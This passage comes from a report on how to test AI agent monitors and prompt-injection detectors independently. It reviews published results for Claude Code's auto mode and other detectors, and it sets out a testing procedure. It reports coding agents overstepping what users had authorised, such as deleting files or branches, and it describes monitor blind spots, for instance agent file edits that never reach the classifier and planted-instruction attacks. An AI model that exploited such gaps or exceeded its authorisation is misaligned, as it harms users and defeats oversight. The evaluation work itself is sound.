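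Unfamiliar tools caused much more trouble. Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names from the detectors at test time. The detector that reads the order of calls fell from 0.936 with every name visible to 0.674 with none, while the one that reads only behaviour stayed at 0.830. The call-order detector fell below the behaviour detector when about half the calls used unknown tools. No training trace had contained an unknown tool, so it had not learned to handle them. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training, the call-order detector scored 0.943 with every name visible and 0.794 with none. Developers who know to look for this failure can therefore largely repair it.

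On AgentDojo, the three detectors that don't read the text scored lower on held-out attacker goals (0.645 to 0.719) than on held-out user tasks (0.741 to 0.840).

Abbasi and colleagues held out each of AgentDrift's five domains in turn, along with all its tools, and the word-based detector still scored 0.980 or more on the missing domain. The same generator had written every domain, so the telltale words were presumably still there, and even a strict-looking split can't remove a clue that appears throughout the corpus.

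### A monitor trained on neither benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that compares an agent's behaviour with its stated goal. It prompts a general-purpose language model with the user's request and the agent's actions, but no tool outputs, to determine whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. On AgentDojo, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Before running the test, the researchers had registered the prediction that AlignmentCheck would transfer.

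This is good evidence that the task doesn't prevent detectors from working across benchmarks. A monitor that judges whether actions fit the request may depend less on a benchmark's wording, though the researchers say their design cannot show this. Although the monitor was trained on neither benchmark, AgentDojo may still have influenced it. Meta evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with those results in view, which would count as tuning. On AgentDrift, which doesn't raise this concern, the monitor scored 0.856 with Llama and 0.817 with Claude. The Llama score has a different problem, because a Llama 3.3 model wrote AgentDrift's traces.

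Good ranking didn't keep the false-alarm rate stable across datasets. With Claude, the prompt's own decision rule flagged 3.8% of the benign AgentDojo sessions and 31.3% of the attack-free AgentDrift sessions. About a quarter of those attack-free AgentDrift sessions were designed to look suspicious.

### Removing cases that overlap with training data

If overlap between test and training data inflates a detector's score, deleting the overlapping test cases should lower it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports this check on its authors' own detector, a small model that screens Russian and English chat messages. At least 27.1% of the cases in their Russian prompt-injection test, and 21.3% of the prompts in the English safety benchmark Aegis 2.0, overlapped with the training data.

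Deleting the overlapping cases changed the scores little. On Aegis 2.0, removing the exact matches moved F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230, and the strictest removal rule lowered it to 0.809. The largest change was on a set of jailbreak attacks, where recall fell from 80.6% to 78.4%, but that deletion also removed one whole type of attack.

This could mean that the overlap did no harm, or that the remaining cases resemble the training data almost as closely as the deleted ones did. For PIGuard, the results on the two halves of BIPIA support the second explanation. Oblakov and colleagues searched for overlap by comparing runs of words within one language. Their English prompt-injection test is a translation of the Russian one, yet they found an overlap of 0.07%. On the Russian test, the detector had missed only four of 4,417 attacks, so no deletion could have changed its recall much. They conclude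 that this stable score does not resolve the concern about contamination.

Oblakov and colleagues reserved 156 Russian dialogues before development began and scored the finished detector on them once. The detector caught 91% of the attacks, in line with earlier results, but it also flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies, or 56%. On two of the three development sets, it had flagged 4% and 19% of the safe replies. The difference may arise because many of the replies in the reserved set continue a role-play that a jailbreak attempt had started. Although the set is small and unusual, it shows that a developer's own held-out cases can expose a serious weakness if they differ enough from the cases used during development.

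### Separating tuning, overlap, setting and authorship

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 50 test cases for *GuardNet*, their detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, and scored successive versions of the detector on them. Raising the threshold from the default 0.5 to 0.65 increased the final version's F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. On JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark of 200 prompts, the detector's best F1 at any threshold was 0.714. If half of those prompts are harmful, as the published rates imply, a detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.667.

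Tuning the threshold can't explain the whole drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold and it also fell, from 0.947 to 0.747. Choosing the best version on the same 50 cases may have contributed, and so may differences between the two sets. Neves and colleagues also report that ProtectAI v2 scored 1.000 on the 50 cases and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors. They attribute this to memorisation, but did not check what ProtectAI v2 had been trained on. The change of task could produce a similar result, because JBB-Behaviors measures whether a detector flags harmful content rather than whether it detects injected instructions.

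Biswas provides clearer evidence on changes of setting. He set the thresholds of three released detectors so that each flagged about 1% of the benign prompts in one benchmark, then kept those thresholds when testing other kinds of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. He found no near-duplicates between the benchmarks, although that doesn't rule out overlap with the detectors' training data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) likewise found that the best detector changed with the test conditions.

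Detectors may also score lower on other people's benchmarks because those benchmarks are harder. Zavrak trained and tested one type of classifier separately on two benchmarks, so no classifier had to transfer between them. The AUROC was 0.917 on RAS-Eval but only 0.762 on ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks.

In the experiment by Abbasi and colleagues, the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold and the detectors had never trained on AgentDojo, so the collapse must come from differences between the benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in many ways, including their tools, their attacks, how the traces were produced and what counts as a hijack, and the researchers say they can't tell which difference is responsible.

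None of these studies isolates the effect of having the same people write the detector and the tests. PIGuard got its misleading score on a benchmark that others had written. Abbasi and colleagues built the fourth detector in the AgentDrift table from the published design of DriftNet, whose authors also wrote AgentDrift. Their version's F1 on AgentDrift was 0.973, close to the published 0.983, so the high score didn't depend on who ran the test, but it scored 0.481 on AgentDojo.

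Oblakov and colleagues come closest to measuring how a detector's ranking changes when its developers write some of the tests. Their detector ranks third of 35 across nineteen groups of benchmarks, and fifth without the three groups they wrote themselves. But they also used those three during development, so tuning could explain the two-place drop. To isolate the effect of authorship, someone would have to freeze a detector, have its developers and a group of outsiders separately write new cases for the same harms, agent and format, and compare its scores on the two sets.

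## Claude Code's auto mode, tested by its maker and by others

Anthropic and several outside groups tested auto mode, the monitor in the coding agent Claude Code, during 2026. They tested different versions for different harms, so their results can't isolate the effect of authorship either. But readers can compare many published figures for a single product, with miss rates ranging from 5.7% to 81%.

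### Anthropic's own figures

In March 2026 Anthropic published results on three sets of tool calls. Two were the sets of real calls described earlier: 10,000 ordinary calls from employees and 52 "overeager" calls, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what its user had authorised. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts, many of them disguised, to send private data to outsiders.

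The classifier that judges risky actions has two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a quick yes or no. If it flags an action, the second stage takes the same input and reasons about it before making the final decision.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data-theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
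| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% false-alarm rate is the best supported of these figures, because it comes from a large sample of real work. That work was done by Anthropic's employees, though, and may differ from a customer's. The rate is also per call. If false alarms were independent, a session with 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one. Each false alarm disrupts the work little, since Claude receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to proceed.

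The 17% is much less certain. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

Anthropic also used the overeager actions during development, both to tune the first stage for higher recall and to compare options for what the classifier should read. It chose the user's messages and the tool calls. Adding Claude's own messages and the tool outputs made performance worse. Showing only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

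The 17% is therefore partly an in-sample result, and the miss rate on new overeager actions may be higher. The bias is probably smaller than when developers keep patching until they score 100% on their corpus, because Anthropic rejected the design with the fewest misses and left the remaining misses in its published figure. With only 52 cases, chance may well affect the figure more than tuning does.

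In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

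### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In April, researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich published a test of this kind of judgement, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work. The purpose of each request was clear, but many left its scope or exact target vague. For example, a user might ask Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similarly named jobs the user had not mentioned. They used a fixed rule to decide which targets each request covered.

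Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools. It attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these were unsafe because they went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of the unsafe actions through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 74% to 87%, accounting for the fact that one request could produce several actions).

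| Task | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Deleting code branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 115 of 142 | 22 of 111 |

Of the 115 missed actions, 51 never reached the classifier. Auto mode allows edits to project files without sending them to the classifier, because users can review such edits through version control. In this test, the lists of jobs and stored files were project files, and when Claude couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the list instead. Of the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%).

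How often this gap matters depends on the project. Editing a local file doesn't normally cancel a job on a real cluster, but some teams control their servers through files in the project folder. For those teams, auto mode will miss every harmful change the agent makes with its editing tool.

The overall miss rate also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Deleting stored files accounts for 84 of the 142 unsafe actions, and without that task the miss rate would be 64%. The interval applies to new requests of the same four kinds and is a poor guide to other kinds.

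Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result. Claude Opus judged each action against the rule, and a person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44. At that rate, the person would disagree with about 30 of the 253 labels. Even if all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, auto mode would still have missed 76% of the unsafe actions.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction", which seems right. They deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, whereas Anthropic collected cases in which Claude overstepped during ordinary work. A customer's miss rate would depend on the mix of these two kinds of case, and neither study measured how common ambiguous requests are in customers' sessions.

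For work of this sort, though, the test is good evidence that auto mode offered little protection in April. Claude completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks safely without any monitor and 32.8% with auto mode. That is a gain of four tasks, and even that could be chance, since each task was run only once. The researchers wrote the cases and published the results themselves, and Anthropic had no chance to tune auto mode on the cases beforehand.

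### The evidence for the August launch

The next figures come from Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). From 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode unless someone had chosen another mode. An October update extended the default to most Claude apps on those plans.

Anthropic published all the results in the table below, and they support a product decision it had already made. Two outside companies ran the first two tests. Apollo Research is a British AI safety company, and Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to evaluate resistance to planted instructions.

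| Test | Run by | With auto mode | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research | 7% missed | 12% missed before Anthropic's changes |
| 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten runs each | Trajectory Labs | No successful attacks on three Claude models | 0.09% succeeded without auto mode |
| One dangerous command per tester, 1,053 testers | A research vendor | 89% blocked | Testers blocked 13.6% |
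| Real sessions that a safety system had flagged | Anthropic | 2.4% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested | 6.3% with manual approval |

### Apollo Research's second set of attacks

Apollo Research first gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

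On this re-test, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. This is the post's best evidence that the changes did more than patch known cases. The drop from 12% to 7% is harder to interpret because Anthropic reports it only for the shared and unseen attacks together. If the miss rate on the unseen set also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). But Anthropic doesn't publish that starting rate or the number of attacks, so nobody else can calculate a confidence interval.

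It also gives no false-positive rate for the new version, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from blocking more of everything.

Apollo wrote both sets, so the second tests new attacks of the kinds Apollo thinks of. Anthropic warns that the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that nobody should take 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

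Apollo Research published its own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), on 13 July. It confirms that Anthropic implemented the recommendations but gives no miss rates and doesn't mention the re-test, so those figures come only from Anthropic's post. Apollo, which also has an agent-monitoring product and offers similar campaigns to other developers, focuses on lessons for people who build monitors, including when a monitor should step in. A monitor that steps in when the agent first writes a risky change will block work that might never have done harm, but one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to act.

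### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Trajectory Labs planted instructions in material that a coding agent would read, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. A successful attack would have led to harm such as stolen data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded.

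With no successes in 72 scenarios, each run ten times, the 95% upper bound on the share of such scenarios where an attack would succeed at least once in ten runs is about 4%, provided the scenarios are independent. If the true share were 4.1%, a sample of 72 would contain no successes about 5% of the time (0.959⁷² ≈ 0.05). Counting all 720 runs separately would lower the bound to 0.4%, but the ten runs of each scenario share the same task and planted text, so they aren't ten separate attacks.

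Even the 4% applies to Claude and auto mode together. When Trajectory Labs ran the Claude models without auto mode, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average. If that average covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 runs. A monitor that blocked nothing would have produced almost the same result, so the test can't measure auto mode's recall. Anthropic advises readers to treat the figures as measuring the underlying model, though its reason is that the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

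The test was more informative about OpenAI's monitor, the automatic reviewer in its coding agent, Codex. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex with full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% when the reviewer was on. The reviewer, or the change of mode that came with it, stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

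Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and had not adapted them to the models under test. It does not appear to have published its own report, so outsiders cannot inspect the scenarios.

Other figures for Opus 5 suggest that auto mode helps. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic's documentation reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts.

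### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

Anthropic also wanted to know whether auto mode is at least as safe as users who click through permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the commands, and auto mode blocked 937.

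Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. For these commands and testers, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

The comparison is stronger than the 89% figure, because Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only 20, each shown to about 50 people, auto mode would have been tested on only 20 independent cases. Catching 18 of 20 gives an interval of about 70% to 97%, whereas treating all 1,053 as independent gives 87% to 91%. The commands were also meant to be obvious, so the study didn't test ambiguous requests or measure false alarms.

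The testers worked in a practice environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. In March Anthropic had conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The study supports replacing hasty approval with auto mode, and the August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The comparison of flagged sessions comes closest to showing that auto mode works in real use. Anthropic took sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June, using only those from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model then graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

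Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the system flags all 63. If it also flags 937 other manual sessions and 2,562 other auto mode sessions, the seriously harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the total number of sessions in each mode as well as the number flagged.

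### Outside tests after the launch

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results.

According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported successful attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode on 26 August, in small samples and outside the set of 72 scenarios. Crosley notes that this is compatible with zero successes on the fixed set. In a later post, Willison (2026) accepts a reader's objection that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. If so, even a much larger set of prompt-injection scenarios might not have included anything like it.

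In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore Management University, compared auto mode with other systems that approve an agent's commands, using two benchmarks. One of them, SABER, which another group wrote, contains 682 tasks that can lead a coding agent to cause harm. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks (about 134) without a monitor and 14.8% (about 101) with auto mode.

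The second benchmark, which Wu and colleagues built by extending an existing one, has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. The agent caused harm in 71.6% of these tasks without a monitor and in 62.7% with auto mode. Each task has a matched benign case with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the benign cases.

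This test is difficult for auto mode because its classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but no tool outputs. If the agent runs a tool without writing or quoting its code, harmful and harmless versions of the tool look identical to the classifier. Anthropic withheld tool outputs so that instructions planted in them couldn't influence the classifier, and accepted that the classifier would sometimes lack information.

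Wu and colleagues ran the official Claude Code program, but with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna making the classifier's decisions. Their percentages therefore describe auto mode's rules and instructions with a different model making the judgements, not the product that customers use. The runs without a monitor also used a different agent program, which could account for part of the change in harm.

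The researchers also have an interest in the result, because they propose a competing system, Caper. It runs each command in a sandbox, has a model review what the command did, and undoes the effects if the model rejects them. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, using the same two models, the agent caused harm in 10.0% of the SABER tasks and 6.9% of the tasks in their own benchmark. The gain was much larger on their own benchmark, whose tasks they had written to contain the kind of harm that Caper can observe and auto mode can't.

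## Who should write, hold and run an independent test

Readers of the auto mode results often lack information they need, such as the number of attacks or the false-positive rate. The two engineers can avoid this by agreeing on the details with an outside tester before anyone runs their monitor. The steps below are listed in the order they would be carried out, because early mistakes are hard to fix later.

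Much of the procedure already exists for medical software. In guidance from September 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how companies should test software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. The guidance isn't binding, and scans differ greatly from agent sessions, but developers can tune either kind of detector to its test cases.

### Write down the claim and what would refute it

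Suppose the engineers want to claim that their monitor flags at least 80% of coding sessions in which the agent sends credentials to an outside host, and at most 1% of ordinary sessions. They also need a rule for deciding whether the claim has failed. With 100 independent harmful sessions and a 95% interval, 88 or more catches would put the whole interval above 80% and support the 80% claim. A count of 72 or fewer would put the whole interval below 80% and refute the claim, and any number in between would leave it unsettled. The 1% claim needs a similar rule.

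Without such a rule, engineers whose monitor catches 75 can call the result "about 80%". They can also wait until they have seen the results to choose which one to headline. If the monitor's true recall is 70% on each of ten kinds of leak, and the test has 20 cases of each, the monitor has a 30% chance of scoring 90% or better on at least one kind. The FDA therefore asks companies to fix the measures, the definition of a true case and the scoring method before they collect test results. Companies that plan to make several claims should also decide in advance how to adjust the statistics.

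### Freeze the detector and the scoring code

The engineers then save an exact copy of the monitor's rules, instructions, settings and threshold, along with the scoring code. They publish a hash of the files, as the developer of the containment software did.

A threshold must be used only with the trained copy of the detector it was chosen for. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one classifier five times with different random seeds and each time chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on separate validation data. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Engineers who retrain a classifier after registering its threshold may therefore test it at a threshold that no longer suits it.

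A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not how many other versions the engineers registered. They could register five and report only the one that happened to score best, so the tester should accept one version or list them all. A prompted monitor can also change while its files stay the same, if it relies on a model that another company hosts and updates. The engineers should record which version of the model they use, and the tester should run all the cases within a short period.

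### Have other people write or collect the cases

The outside authors need the definition of harm, a description of the agent and its tools, and some knowledge of the work users do with it. They shouldn't see the monitor's rules or the engineers' corpus, because they might imitate what they see. Written cases can cover harms that rarely occur, while cases collected from real sessions are more realistic but include only harm that somebody noticed.

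Shire and Kim's results show how much the source of the harmless test prompts can matter. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. Shire and Kim then added harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the harmless prompts they had curated for the benchmark, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. A developer who had tested only on the curated prompts would have thought the problem solved. Shire and Kim didn't try training on prompts like the public ones, which might have helped. They chose both sets to be difficult, so neither gives a false-positive rate for ordinary traffic.

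The engineers may object to a case before the test if it falls outside the claim, for example because the agent in it uses a web browser that the monitor doesn't cover. They shouldn't be able to remove cases once they know the results. The FDA allows companies to add difficult cases to a test set, but not to choose cases according to how the device performed on them. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat an earlier version of the monitor, the new score will measure how well the patches work, not recall on attacks in general.

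### Keep the cases sequestered

The tester, or someone else outside the engineers' company, holds the cases and gives the engineers only summary scores. The FDA recommends a "firewall" between a device's developers and its test data, and a log of who used the data, under what conditions and with what results.

A secret test set can easily leak when the monitor is an online service, because every trace the tester submits goes to the engineers' servers and may stay in their logs. Running a copy of the monitor on the tester's own computers is safer. If the engineers can't supply one, the tester should assume after one run that they have seen the whole set.

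### Run the monitor and label the cases separately

An agent may ignore an instruction that a case's author planted, or do something harmful in a session that was meant to be benign. Someone therefore has to read and label the sessions without seeing the monitor's verdicts. The FDA applies a similar rule to studies of scans, where the doctors who establish whether an abnormality is present shouldn't be the ones whose readings the study measures. It also asks companies to report how many doctors made that judgment, what instructions they had and how the company resolved disagreements.

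The people who label the cases can have information that the monitor lacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST used language models to search records of agent tests for cheating, and the models did this more reliably when they were given each task's intended solution. People labelling a monitor's test cases could similarly read the author's plan for each case, as long as they check what the agent actually did.

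The tester also has to set up the monitor correctly. One wrong setting can ruin a detector's score, as happened to Sheltron in Liu's test, and a developer can blame a poor result on the tester's settings. The monitor's engineers should therefore supply installation instructions and a few practice traces with the expected verdicts. If the tester's copy gives different verdicts on those traces, the engineers and the tester can correct the installation together before the test begins.

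### Publish the result, whatever it is

Before the test, the engineers should agree in writing that the tester will publish the result by a certain date. Otherwise, they could commission several tests and publish only the best result. If five testers each test a monitor with a true recall of 70% on 50 different harmful traces, the best result will average about 77%, even if all five did everything right. A test that was stopped early also needs an explanation, because stopping is an easy way to avoid a bad result.

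### Retire old cases and re-test after changes

The FDA discourages companies from testing on the same data repeatedly, because they may tune the software to it, deliberately or not. It recognises that new scans are hard to get, and recommends these controls, along with the firewall and log, for companies that want to reuse some:

- Draw the cases for each test at random from a larger database that keeps growing.
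- Retire cases that no longer represent current practice.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how many times anyone can use a case.
- Report results separately for cases from earlier tests and for new ones.

The record should also cover results that the company didn't report to the FDA.

A tester who has 1,000 traces and draws 200 at random for each test will have used about two-thirds of them after five tests, so the database has to grow quickly. Reporting results on old and new traces separately can reveal tuning. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 old harmful traces but only 36 of 50 new ones, the engineers have probably fitted it to the old ones, although the new ones may also be harder.

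A test result applies only to the version tested. The FDA may treat changes to a device's algorithm, training data or parameters as significant, and it recommends comparing the new version with the old one on the same data if possible. For a monitor, significant changes would include a new threshold, a new underlying model or rewritten instructions. Changes to the agent matter too, because new tools allow new kinds of harm. Engineers who patch the monitor every week can't commission a full test each time, but they could have one release tested each quarter and publish the figure only for that release.

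### Five questions about independence

Developers often call a test "independent" when outsiders did only part of the work. It helps to ask separately who wrote the cases, who held them, who ran the test, who paid for it and who could edit the report. The table gives the answers for four invented tests of the engineers' monitor.

| Test | Wrote the cases | Held the cases | Ran the test | Paid | Could edit the report |
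|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | A university | Nobody, since anyone can download them | The engineers | The engineers | The engineers |
| Audit | The engineers | The engineers | An auditor | The engineers | The auditor |
| Commissioned test | A consultancy | The consultancy | The consultancy | The engineers | The engineers |
| Competitor's test | A competitor | The competitor | The competitor | The competitor | The competitor |

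If the engineers test the monitor themselves on a public benchmark, they can run it 20 times, patch it between runs and report only the last score. An auditor who runs the monitor on traces the engineers wrote will count the results honestly, but every trace will reflect the engineers' ideas about harm. A consultancy's test may be excellent, but if the engineers control the report, they can delete the paragraph about false alarms before publication.

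The competitor's test is independent of the engineers on all five questions, but the competitor has its own reasons to choose cases that the monitor will miss. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, had its largest advantage over auto mode on the benchmark they built themselves. The same questions therefore apply to anyone who gains from the result.

Payment is probably the least serious of the five problems if the engineers and the tester have fixed everything else in advance, because it can't change how many traces a frozen monitor catches. Payment can still influence a tester who hopes for more work, so the fee shouldn't depend on the result. Control of the report matters more than payment. Apollo Research wrote and held the second set of attacks on auto mode and ran the re-test, but only Anthropic published the miss rates.

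### The FTC's case against Workado

A seller can rely on a test that outsiders wrote, ran and published, and still make a claim that the test doesn't support. Workado, an American company, sold a detector of AI-written text mainly to marketers and other writers, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the *Complaint* (2025) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, the figure came from students in Norway who had developed the free model Workado built its product on. They had made the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research paper summaries, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and tested it on data they hadn't used for training.

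The students had also published results for non-academic text, which was closer to what Workado's customers submitted. Their best accuracy on this text was 74.5%, and the model identified 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado hadn't tested its product on such text. It had also advertised the detector for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had trained the model only on text from ChatGPT.

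In the press release announcing the case, the FTC gave 53% as the model's accuracy on general text, but in the complaint that figure is the recall. If the students got both figures from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones. Its main weakness would then be missing AI text, which a single accuracy figure wouldn't reveal.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025, it may not make claims about how well its AI-content detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence each time it makes them. For any test it relies on, it must keep the test data and its records of:

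- the test protocol and any changes to it;
- the steps taken to avoid overlap between training and test data;
- the reasons why the test data suit the product's expected use.

It must also keep any test or complaint that calls the claim into question, for five years after it last makes the claim.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require third-party testing. The FTC declined, saying evidence "can include independent testing" but the order was already adequate. So Workado could still rely on its own tests if they met the order's standard. The order binds only Workado and covers only detectors of AI-generated content, so it sets no rule for agent monitors. The FTC's approach to AI companies may also change. It later set aside an order against Rytr, another AI company, partly because it considered that the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation.

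### Guidance on outside testing of AI systems

Public bodies published several documents on AI evaluation in 2026, but an evaluator of agent monitors will have to adapt them. CAISI's draft AI 800-2, open for comment until 31 March, describes practices for automated benchmark tests and is intended partly for outside evaluators. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards or how to build new evaluations. It also leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents, though many of its practices apply to agent tests too.

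NIST has also begun testing models on data that their developers can't see beforehand. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that process both images and text. A similar service for monitors would give developers an outside body to hold their test cases. In August, NIST (2026) announced its TEVV-Athlon framework, which does cover agents but is a general structure that evaluators adapt to each application.

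### Outsiders lack access and realistic data

The engineers may object that no outsider can write realistic cases without reading customers' private sessions. One answer is an embedded evaluator, who has an outside employer but works inside the company with access to real sessions. This person can label live traffic and check which version of the monitor is running. But the company still decides which logs the evaluator can read, and a confidentiality agreement may let the company remove findings from the report. After months among the developers, the evaluator may also come to share their ideas about harm. Embedded evaluators are therefore better suited to labeling real sessions than to inventing new attacks, and they need a contractual right to publish.

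Another answer is escrow, in which a third party holds both the monitor and the traces on its own computers and releases only the counts. The engineers keep their rules private and don't see the customer's sessions. NIST (2026) describes a CAISI research project that aims to meet the needs of developers and data owners as well as evaluators' standards of rigour. CAISI's partner appears to be OpenMined, a non-profit that NIST says has signed a research agreement with it. Someone still has to read and label the traces, and this has to happen inside the secure system too.

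Companies could also pool their incidents, which would give outside authors realistic material with little effort from each company. But monitor developers would read the same incidents and patch their products, so the organisation running the pool should score every registered monitor on a new incident before releasing the details. The pool would still omit incidents that nobody noticed.

Of these arrangements, escrow suits a small developer best, because the customer's data can stay private without anyone having to work in the developer's office. Embedded evaluators make more sense for a large company with a lot of live traffic.

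### Nobody can check a secret test set

A hidden test set may still contain wrong labels or unfair cases, so secrecy alone does not show that it is good. Shire and Kim point out that the developers of two released prompt-injection detectors report results on private held-out sets that are not frozen and that outsiders cannot verify.

Delayed release solves much of this. The tester publishes a hash of the cases and labels before the test and releases the files once the set is retired. Anyone can then confirm that the files are unchanged, check the labels and, if the engineers allow it, run the frozen monitor again. The tester should add a long random string to the files before hashing them. Otherwise, a developer could work out the contents of a file of 20 yes-or-no labels by hashing all 1,048,576 combinations until one matched.

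The drawback is that errors may be found only after customers have relied on the result. CAISI suggests that evaluators share records for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest hidden. If the tester releases 50 of 500 traces, chosen at random, and reviewers find no wrong labels, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all 500 labels are wrong. If even the subset must stay private, CAISI recommends publishing other details, such as the settings and how reviewers checked the records.

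### Independent tests cost money and go out of date

Labelling is likely to be a large part of the cost. If two people each spend half an hour on each of 500 traces, labelling takes 500 hours. If ten developers share the set, each pays for 50 hours. The tester then scores more monitors on the same cases, but this does little harm if each developer submits one frozen version and learns only its overall score.

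A developer who can't afford a full independent test can still ask outsiders to write and hold a few dozen traces. The confidence interval will be wide, but the engineers won't have tuned the monitor on those traces or shaped them with their own ideas. The developer should limit its claim to what a test this small can support.

Test results soon go out of date because both monitors and attacks change. Under the FTC's order, Workado's evidence must be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" whenever it repeats a claim. The engineers could follow the same rule by showing the monitor's version and the test date beside the figure on their web page, and removing the figure when they release a version that differs materially from the one the tester ran.

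## Which cases, how many, and at what threshold

Once an outside tester agrees to hold the cases and run the monitor, someone has to choose the test cases. The engineers need harmful cases to test their claim of at least 80% recall on credential leaks, and ordinary ones to test their claim of at most 1% false positives.

### Where harmful cases come from

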